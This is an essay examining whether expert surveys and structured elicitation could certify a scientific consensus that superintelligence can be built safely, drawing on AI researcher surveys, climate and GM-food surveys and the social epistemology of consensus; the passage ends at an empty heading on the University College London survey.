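# Expert surveys and structured elicitation as evidence of consensus on AI safety

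## What a survey would have to show

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Lifting the prohibition would require "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as firm support from the public. To apply the first condition, somebody would have to find out whether the consensus exists. Social scientists and forecasters have formal methods for establishing what experts think, and researchers have used several of them to study opinion about AI since the 2010s.

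The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and people well outside the field, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and the institute's own release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). By July 2026 the count had reached 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The count is weak evidence of scientific consensus, because scientists and non-scientists sign the same list and nobody knows how many experts read the text and decided against signing. Besides, a signature expresses support for the prohibition, while the condition for lifting it concerns a different belief, that the builders will keep superintelligence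 safe and under control.

The text contains no method for measuring that belief, no body that would declare a consensus and no level of agreement that would count as broad. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He signed the statement, but he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark's reply works as a defence of a two-line appeal, but it leaves the definitions to whoever later has to apply the condition.

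Other campaigners have since adopted the condition in slightly different words. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by labour, religious and AI campaign organisations, calls for the same prohibition. The version on the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI* requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the original has "will". An expert might well believe that a careful team can build a safe superintelligence and still doubt that the companies racing to build one will do so.

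### Four ways of measuring expert opinion

In a mass survey, researchers list the people they might invite (the sampling frame), send a questionnaire to all of them or to a random sample, and count the answers. The best-known series on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, later analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and believe theirs is the largest such sample. Mass surveys reach far more scientists than the handful who speak in public, but organisers usually learn little about the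 reasoning behind each answer.

A forecasting tournament involves fewer people than a survey and requires more of them. Participants give numerical probabilities for events with dates attached, usually with their reasons, and the organisers score the forecasts once the dates have passed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 88 superforecasters (generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments) and 74 experts on AI and other large-scale risks. In a standing panel, organisers return to the same group at intervals. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, in which panellists returned to a question from the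 summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, so the organisers could see how opinion had changed.

In performance-weighted judgment, the analyst first gives each expert a set of calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For example, an expert might be asked for ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten, and would score badly if they contained it only four times in ten. The analyst then combines the experts' answers to the main question into a pooled estimate, giving more weight to those who scored well. A minority view can dominate this estimate if the minority did much better on the test. A government that wanted the most accurate available estimate might prefer this method, but it could not tell from the pooled number alone whether the experts agreed.

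The Delphi method consists of repeated anonymous questionnaires. Between rounds, the organisers show panellists the group's earlier answers and reasons, and panellists may then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks and judged who was most vulnerable and who bore responsibility. Opinions may converge between rounds because panellists learn from one another's reasons or because they drift towards the majority, and the final figures look the same in both cases.

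### Acceptance, low averages and shared uncertainty

All four methods can yield a result that a newspaper would report as expert consensus. That result could be that most experts accept a proposition, such as "it is safe", that the average of their risk estimates is low, or that they agree about how uncertain the matter is. The difference matters a good deal for the Statement's condition.

Suppose a government asks ten experts for the probability that a proposed superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone, including the experts, will call the system safe if that probability is below 1%. The table shows three invented panels.

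| Panel | The ten estimates | Average | Experts who accept "it is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | four at 0.1%, six at 1.5% | 0.94% | 4 of 10 |
| B | nine at 0.1%, one at 30% | 3.09% | 9 of 10 |
| C | ten at 20%, each with a range of 1% to 60% | 20% | 0 of 10 |

Panel A passes on the average but fails on acceptance. Six of its ten experts think the system is unsafe, and the mean falls below the limit only because of four very low estimates. In panel B, nine experts are satisfied, but one alarmed expert pushes the mean to three times the limit. The members of panel C all agree that the risk is high and that nobody can say how high.

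Experts differ in how much risk they would accept. One researcher may call a 2% risk safe because the expected benefits are large, while another may consider 0.1% too high. An analyst who has only the experts' probability estimates therefore cannot work out how many of them would accept the proposition, and has to ask them.

The kind of agreement in panel C also appears in actual data, though less neatly. Grace and colleagues found a wide range of views on almost every question in 2023, and some of the strongest agreement was about how open the future is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the total variation in expert forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. Each made up roughly half. Better evidence might reduce both, but for now anyone who claims the science is settled has to account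 for them.

### What a certifying study must settle

A certifying question is one put to experts so that an authority can use their answers to decide whether superintelligence counts as safe to build. Anyone planning a survey with such a question would first have to choose whom to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they compiled one from the bylines of 43,325 articles. Their list included people who apply AI tools in other sciences as well as people who develop them. The word "scientific" in the Statement could describe that population or the much smaller group who study how to control advanced systems, and the two groups may have different views.

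The people invited must then answer, and some refuse on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told Scientific American that he read the ESPAI questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If those who decline hold different opinions from those who reply, the result has nonresponse bias, which a larger sample does not correct.

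A survey would also have to specify the exact proposition, because a conscientious expert could answer yes to one version and no to another. The Statement's own supporters describe it in different ways. In Hardin's release, Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Russell asks for "adequate safety measures", which a system could meet while still posing some risk. The release also defines superintelligence more loosely, with "most cognitive tasks" where the Statement has "essentially all".

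The organisers would also have to choose whether to combine answers by taking a mean, a median or a count of those who accept the proposition. They would have to say in advance whether "broad" means six experts in ten or nine, and whether a firm minority of specialists could block the result. Insincere answers would be a bigger problem for a certifying study than for an ordinary survey. Any single reply to a questionnaire about AI now has little effect. If the replies could lift a prohibition, researchers whose employers hope to build superintelligence would have a reason to understate the risk, and those who want the prohibition to last would have a reason to overstate it.

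### What researchers have asked so far

Most existing studies deal with risk, timing or priorities. The ESPAI organisers ask when machines will outperform humans at every task and how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists have estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance that AI directly causes such a catastrophe. In the expert canvassing for Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 48% thought it likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level ability, could at some point pose an existential risk, and 47% thought it unlikely.

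O'Donovan and colleagues object to such questions because they think asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They instead asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This is evidence of researchers' priorities, but it is not an estimate of risk, let alone a verdict on safety, because a researcher who worries most about misuse next year may still think superintelligence is dangerous.

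Experts agree most readily about what developers should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports how 51 of 92 invited specialists rated 50 statements about good practice at AGI laboratories. Of these respondents, 98% agreed that the laboratories should, among other things, assess risks before deployment and submit to outside audits. In a survey of 475 people for the AAAI, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI (2025) reports which ethical challenges respondents considered most pressing and which strategies they thought would help. An expert can support all of these measures without believing that they would be enough.

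None of these studies asked experts directly about the Statement's condition, though several came close. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about superintelligence by name. Respondents gave a 31% probability that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is a forecast of outcomes, and a respondent who thought the engineering problem solvable could still give it out of pessimism about politics. The 2025 Delphi panel estimated risks twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations, so its members did judge the danger given some safeguards. But they were considering AI in general, and only over the years to 2030.

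Other researchers have asked about parts of the safety problem. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents read Russell's description of the worry that an advanced system will do exactly what its makers ask for and not what they want. About 57% rated this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but a hard problem may still have a solution. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, addressed the word "controllably" more directly by asking 111 experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, although only about ten safety researchers took part.

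The survey that comes closest is probably *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which polled about 125 researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It asked whether the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". The respondents were volunteers, nearly all of whom had seen a post on one web forum, and they were judging the field's progress in 2024, a narrower question than whether anyone could ever build superintelligence safely. The survey also asked them to predict their colleagues' answers. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought the rest of the community did, so researchers can misjudge what their colleagues believe even in a small field whose members read one another's work.

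## When agreement among experts is evidence, and how surveys showed it in other sciences

If a survey found that nine in ten experts believe developers can build superintelligence safely, people would still need a reason to think the experts are right. Agreement is stronger evidence when the experts reached their views independently. If ten doctors examine a patient separately and make the same diagnosis, the patient has good reason to accept it. If nine of them copied it from the first doctor's notes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first doctor's opinion.

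### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic formal argument for trusting a majority in 1785. He considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. His theorem needs two assumptions about the voters, which go by the names of competence and independence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Competence means that each voter has the same probability p of picking the correct answer, and that p is greater than one half. Independence means that one voter's mistake does not make another voter's mistake any more or less likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

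P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. If p is 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the probability approaches certainty. Below one half the effect reverses. With p at 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time, and anyone who wanted the truth would do better to ask one of them.

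Experts are usually more competent than other people, but their p is not above one half on every question. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the real cause was bacteria. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, attributes the persistence of this error to several causes that all happened to favour the acid theory. An influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Accepted physiology made it hard to believe that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took indefinitely than they could from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics. A poll of specialists in 1974 would presumably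 have found overwhelming agreement on the wrong answer, however many took part.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019) argues that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. The ulcer case helps to show why. Across all medical questions, the specialists were probably right more often than not, so they look competent. But a misleading paper they had all read would mislead them together, so their errors were not independent. An analyst can try to restore independence by considering only the ulcer question and taking the paper as given. The specialists' remaining errors may well be independent, but each specialist was more likely to be wrong than right on that question, so they no longer meet the competence condition.

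Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises. They keep the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones. They had already proved a theorem of this kind from weaker assumptions (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012), in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

### Shared errors and the effective number of experts

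A standard formula in statistics gives the cost of shared error. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, every estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error with variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent experts, r is zero and this shrinks to σ²/n. The effective number of experts, n_eff, is the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as that of the n correlated ones. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

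n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r at 0.1, 2,000 experts carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

| Experts surveyed | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 95 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

n_eff never rises above 1/r, however many experts the organisers add. Each expert's error has a shared part and an individual part, and averaging cancels only the individual parts. Suppose a typical expert's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. The average of 2,000 independent experts would typically be off by about 0.2 points. If the shared part accounted for a tenth of the variance (r = 0.1), the average would typically be off by about 3.2 points.

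The value 0.1 is only an illustration. To measure r, an analyst would need a series of similar questions whose correct answers are now known, and no such series exists for superintelligence. AI researchers are likely to share errors because they learn from the same textbooks, read the same papers and test many of the same systems. The formula also assumes that every pair of experts has the same correlation, which is rarely true. If a field contains a large school of thought and a small one whose members trained separately, one more answer from the small school can be worth more than another thousand from the large one, provided the analyst gives it enough weight.

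Large samples still help in checking whether a consensus exists, because they measure precisely what a profession believes. They do far less to show whether that belief is correct, and a survey's margin of error does not cover the chance that the profession is wrong.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Philosophers have asked when an outsider who cannot judge the evidence may infer from experts' agreement that a claim is true. Alvin Goldman's proposal, which Miller discusses, resembles Condorcet's. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Disciples who repeat whatever a guru teaches therefore add nothing to the guru's word. Miller thinks Goldman overemphasises causal independence. Scientists who divide up the work and criticise one another's results often do better than isolated individuals,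 even though their opinions depend on one another, as they also do in a Delphi panel.

Miller asks what best explains the agreement. The experts may know the truth, but they may also have reached it by luck, all been misled by the evidence, or chosen to present a common front. In 1956, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, and the leading geneticists who drafted it concealed major disagreements about which doses were safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

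According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation of agreement that has three features, each a matter of degree. One, which he calls social calibration, is that the experts mean the same thing by their key terms and accept the same standards of evidence. Agreement on the document adopted at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo arguably lacked this feature, because communities with very different views could each read terms such as "reproductive rights" in their own way. Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science, regards opinion surveys as the standard example of merely accidental agreement. Pollsters do not check that respondents understand a question in the same way, and they can change the result by paraphrasing it. Fuller would require scientists to share a conceptual understanding of their theory, but Miller requires less. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics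 means, but they all use the same mathematics, so they can have a genuine consensus about whatever follows from it.

Another feature is apparent consilience, which means that several kinds of evidence, gathered by different methods, seem to support the same conclusion, and that the group has not ignored or suppressed evidence against its view. Miller requires only apparent consilience because scientists have no agreed procedure for weighing different kinds of evidence against one another.

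The remaining feature is social diversity. Miller imagines that studies of populations and of smoke chemistry all suggest that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that tobacco companies funded every one of them. The studies still agree, but the funding explains their agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would want the consensus to include researchers without ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers.

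The philosopher Aviezer Tucker counts an agreement as a consensus only if nobody dissents, at least among experts. Miller does not require unanimity and answers Tucker with a calculation. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%.

In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reviews other philosophers' objections to these conditions. Jacob Stegenga denies that social diversity is necessary in principle. It tends to help a group take in all the available evidence and assess it in several ways, but Stegenga thinks rigorous methods can do this too, and that too much diversity makes individual interpretation harder to constrain. Luca Gasparri objects that Miller describes the signs of a sound consensus but not how experts come to share beliefs and trust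 one another. Miriam Solomon is more sceptical of consensus than any of them. She argues that scientists are justified in agreeing only when one theory has all the empirical success, which she thinks is rare.

If Stegenga is right that the quality of the evidence alone makes a consensus credible, the number of scientists who agree adds nothing, and an official might as well read the evidence instead of a survey. Miller makes a similar argument against the historian Naomi Oreskes, who defends the consensus on climate change by listing the theory's scientific virtues. Under his own conditions, the number who agree can still count as evidence, but only after somebody has examined the evidence and the group behind the consensus. A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct, but outsiders would have to judge it by the experts' reasons, because the agreement gives them no additional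 grounds for belief.

### Surveys of climate scientists

The best-known surveys of scientific consensus concern human-caused climate change. In January 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago published a survey of Earth scientists. They invited 10,257 people, drawn mainly from a directory of geoscientists at universities and government research facilities, to answer a questionnaire that took less than two minutes. Of these, 3,146 completed it, a response rate of 30.7%, and 90% of those who took part worked in the United States. The survey had two main questions. The first asked whether mean global temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed roughly constant compared with levels before 1800, and 90% answered that they had risen. The second asked whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures", and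 82% said yes.

The figure that became famous, 97.4%, came from a much smaller group, the 79 respondents who named climate science as their field and had devoted more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers to climate change. Of the 77 who answered the question about human activity, 75 said yes. Economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, were the most doubtful, with 48 of 103 agreeing. Doran and Zimmerman (2009) responded to published comments on the paper later that year in *Reply to Comments on "Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change"*.

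*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey ten years later. The researchers invited 10,929 Earth scientists in September 2019, and 2,780 (about 25%) responded, according to *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, an account from Louisiana State University, where Doran now worked. The new wording was stricter, because respondents who agreed had to say that the Earth was warming "mostly because of human activity", whereas in 2009 they only had to call human activity a significant factor. Agreement still rose, most steeply among the groups that had been most sceptical.

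| Group | 2009: human activity is a significant factor | 2019: warming is mostly due to human activity |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents to the question | 82% | 91.1% |
| Economic geologists | 47% | 84.1% |
| Meteorologists | 64% | 91% |
| Climate specialists | 97.4% of 77 | 98.7% of 153 |

The definition of a specialist also changed. In 2009 respondents described their own expertise, while Myers and colleagues independently confirmed the expertise of the 153 people in the later group. Agreement was 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019.

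Critics often object that these groups are small. If the 77 people were a random sample, agreement among 75 of them would put the true figure between about 91% and 99%, so chance alone cannot explain such a lopsided result. How people came to be in the group is a more serious issue. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, warn that very narrow samples are prone to self-selection and echo-chamber effects, and that scientists have used the notion of a "true expert" to shut important voices out of a debate. They prefer large samples from many fields, which make it harder for a sceptic to allege cherry-picking.

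Researchers who favour specialist samples reply that including non-specialists answers a different question. The economist Richard Tol showed in 2016 that existing studies could yield levels of agreement from 7% to 100%, depending on the subgroup. But the 7% came from people chosen because they were unconvinced that humans cause warming, so it does not measure agreement among scientists in general. Agreement rose steadily with expertise in several studies that defined expertise differently, which is better evidence than the figure for any single subgroup. This pattern fits the view that knowledge produces agreement, though it would also appear if people who already accepted the claim were more likely to enter the field. By 2019 the gap between specialists and other Earth scientists had narrowed considerably, which makes the choice of group matter less. The same pattern may not hold in AI,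 where researchers still dispute who the specialists are.

In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) used public statements rather than a questionnaire to classify 1,372 researchers as convinced or unconvinced that human greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming in the second half of the twentieth century. They measured expertise by the number of climate papers each researcher had published and how often others cited them. Among the 200 most-published researchers, 97% to 98% were convinced. The unconvinced had far less expertise and prominence, according to Stanford's release, *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis* (2010).

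The climate scientists who write the blog RealClimate observed that scientists seldom reply to direct questions about consensus. The study by Anderegg and colleagues avoids this old problem because it has no response rate. Anderegg and colleagues also answered critics of their classification on RealClimate, where they wrote that only three of the 1,372 researchers fell into both camps, and that two of those three had added their names to a statement they did not support. The two camps were therefore distinct, but scientists who keep their doubts private or never sign anything could not appear in either. Anyone who suspects that journals favour the majority will also distrust publication counts, since dissenters would then look less expert partly because they dissent.

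None of the questionnaires got replies from most of the people invited, and some had far lower response rates than Doran's. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* draws on a 2013 survey that used a convenience sample of 4,491 valid addresses and got 286 usable replies. Vickers and colleagues provide a hint about what non-respondents might think. They asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus". A third replied, and 93.2% of these agreed. Halfway through the survey the figure had been 95.2%, so only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. If those who never answered resemble those who answered late, published figures are slightly too high. A bias of that size would not threaten the finding on climate, but it could matter a great deal to a result close to a threshold.

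Vickers and colleagues intended their 93.2% as a baseline, to show what a survey finds when the consensus is about as firm as any in science. Respondents may tick "disagree" because they think science never removes all doubt, enjoy being contrary or were not paying attention. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed at first. About six months later, the organisers asked again with a Spanish sentence that avoided "beyond reasonable doubt", and more than 99% agreed. An authority that required 95% agreement for a certifying question could therefore reject a proposition that almost every expert accepts.

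Counts of published papers also support the climate surveys. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) examined a sample of 3,000 papers, found four whose abstracts were implicitly or explicitly sceptical of human-caused warming, and concluded that agreement in the literature exceeds 99%. An abstract that does not reject a claim does not necessarily endorse it, although researchers do stop stating a claim once their field takes it for granted. But counting abstracts avoids the problem of nonresponse that questionnaires face, and the two methods are unlikely to err in the same direction by chance.

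### The safety of genetically modified foods

Surveys on genetically modified (GM) foods come closer to a certifying question, because they asked scientists whether something was safe. The Pew Research Center (2015) asked both the American public and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), "Do you think it is generally safe or unsafe to eat genetically modified foods?" Among the scientists, 88% said that it was safe, against 37% of the public, the widest gap among the issues that Pew highlighted. The sample of 3,748 AAAS members was large, but the society covers all the sciences, so most respondents had no special knowledge of toxicology or plant genetics.

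GMO Free USA emphasized this in an editorial that appeared in GMWatch's *GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey* (2015). Pew had not tested what the respondents knew about genetic modification, so some may not have understood the term. The editorial also contrasted the AAAS result with surveys of health professionals, who seemed to disagree. The group campaigns against GM foods, but its complaint about method is fair, and in Miller's terms it concerns calibration. The phrase "generally safe" is also vague. One scientist may take it to cover every GM product on sale, and another may take it to mean that genetic modification adds no risk of its own. Critics of the climate surveys could at least check whether agreement was higher among specialists than in the general sample, but Pew's headline figure doesn't allow this comparison.

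Pew also found that AAAS members favoured the use of animals in research by 89% to 9%, which it called a strong consensus. Whether to experiment on animals is largely a moral question, so scientists' agreement on it is poor evidence that they have discovered anything, even though the percentages in the two results are similar. A judgement that a food is safe enough to eat combines a factual estimate of harm with a view about how much risk is acceptable.

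The 88% figure is more convincing alongside reviews of the research itself. Collins reports in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no persuasive evidence that genetically engineered crops had caused health or environmental problems, and that a review of EU-funded research reached a similar conclusion. Readers who doubt that AAAS members in fields such as physics know much about these crops can consult the reviews instead of the survey.

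### What supported these results, and what superintelligence lacks

In both fields, experts had reviewed a large literature before anyone polled them. In the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, wrote only that "the balance of evidence suggests" a human influence. By 2021 it called that influence an established fact. Agreement in the surveys grew over much of the same period, as one would expect if scientists were responding to evidence. Doran and Zimmerman polled their colleagues partly because the public wrongly believed that scientists were still divided. A government that used a survey to certify consensus and lift a prohibition would be giving the survey a much larger role than these surveys had.

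Scientists could also observe outcomes. Thermometers had recorded the warming before Doran and Zimmerman asked about its cause, and people had been eating GM foods for about two decades when Pew published its survey. The questions were about things that already existed, not about how hot the world would be in 2100 or whether every future GM crop would be safe.

For superintelligence, only the literature exists, and only in part. Researchers have written at length about how to align and control advanced AI, and they can run experiments on current models, but they have no superintelligence to study and no outcomes to observe. A certifying question would concern a system that developers might build by methods nobody has invented yet. Social calibration is weak too. Even the Statement's supporters describe the safety they want in different ways, so experts could all call a system "safe" and mean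 different things. Many of the people who know the most advanced models best work for the companies that build them, which bears on Miller's condition of social diversity.

A defender of certifying surveys could answer that engineers approve bridges before anyone builds them. Engineers can do this because the same mechanics has worked in thousands of earlier bridges, and a new bridge is usually within the range of what they have tested. AI researchers could try to build a comparable record by applying a safety method to a series of increasingly capable systems and publishing both the failures and the successes. If the method kept working, their agreement would rest on observed outcomes, though only for systems weaker than the one in question. They would still have to assume that the method works on a system that is better than its testers at essentially every cognitive task. If that assumption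 were wrong, everyone who relied on it would make the same mistake, and a larger survey would not reveal it.

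## Large surveys of published AI researchers

Several teams have surveyed large samples of AI researchers about their beliefs on superintelligence, which nobody can yet check against outcomes. The two largest surveys are ESPAI and one from University College London (UCL), and their best-known results seem to conflict. Scientific American reported that half the respondents to the 2023 ESPAI put the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's account of its own findings, reports that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about it.

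### How ESPAI works

Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in selected leading venues during the previous year. In 2022 they used NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 people took part. In October 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and 2,778 people took part. Researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so adding venues probably does not explain the changes between rounds. The peer-reviewed results of the 2023 survey came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Grace ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts has said only that the results are coming soon, and the 2023 figures appear to be the latest it has published.

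No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. The organisers give most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets them cover many topics without asking anyone for hours of work. In 2023, for example, each person estimated when AI would manage four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Because the assignment is random, each subgroup is a fair sample of everyone who took part. The organisers can also give different subgroups different wordings of the same question and compare the answers.

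For questions about dates, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points and then average the curves. In 2023 the averaged curve gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A similar question about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance by 2116. The range of uncertainty around the HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects only the larger sample, which made the estimate of average opinion more precise, and not growing agreement among respondents.

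HLMI is a lower threshold than superintelligence, because it includes a machine that does every task only slightly better than a person. The organisers also asked about AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave such AI a 10% chance of existing within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Many respondents therefore think that decades could separate HLMI from anything the *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit, and their views on the risks of HLMI may not apply to superintelligence.

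### What respondents expect from advanced AI

All respondents received the main question about consequences. They assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction). In 2023, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, while 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

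Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Of all respondents, 64% put some probability on both extremes. A journalist could truthfully report from the same question both that most AI researchers are optimistic and that most see a serious chance of disaster.

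Respondents also received one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% when the stated cause was AI advances in general, 5% when it was advances within the next 100 years, and 10% when it was humans being unable to control advanced AI. Across these three questions and the five-outcome question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

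*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for the general version as 16.2% and reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University, who answered an adapted form of the question before the event. The event's organisers changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but they think self-selection also explains part of the gap, since people who attend an evening event on existential risk tend to be worried about it already. The comparison shows why ESPAI's organisers start from a list of published authors instead of asking for volunteers.

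"Extinction" only loosely describes what the ESPAI respondents were estimating. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability they assigned to literal extinction and how much to severe disempowerment or other catastrophes. She has some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. Several respondents wrote in other dangers, and researchers she meets often seem more concerned about those.

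AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so the rounds can be compared.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
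| Respondents who want safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The figure in the third row stayed at 5%, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates fell even though respondents now expected HLMI 13 years sooner. ESPAI therefore provides no evidence that researchers grew more alarmed about extremely bad outcomes in the year ChatGPT became famous.

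These numbers are limited evidence about whether the Statement's condition has been met. Suppose an authority would call advanced AI safe only if the chance of an extremely bad outcome were below 5%, which most engineers would consider a very generous limit. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher, so only 42% would have said that HLMI met that limit. This is good evidence that researchers did not agree at the time that HLMI would be safe. But respondents were forecasting outcomes in general, and ESPAI had no question about a particular system that had passed years of tests. Someone who gave a 20% chance of disaster in 2023 might give 1% for such a system.

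### The University College London survey

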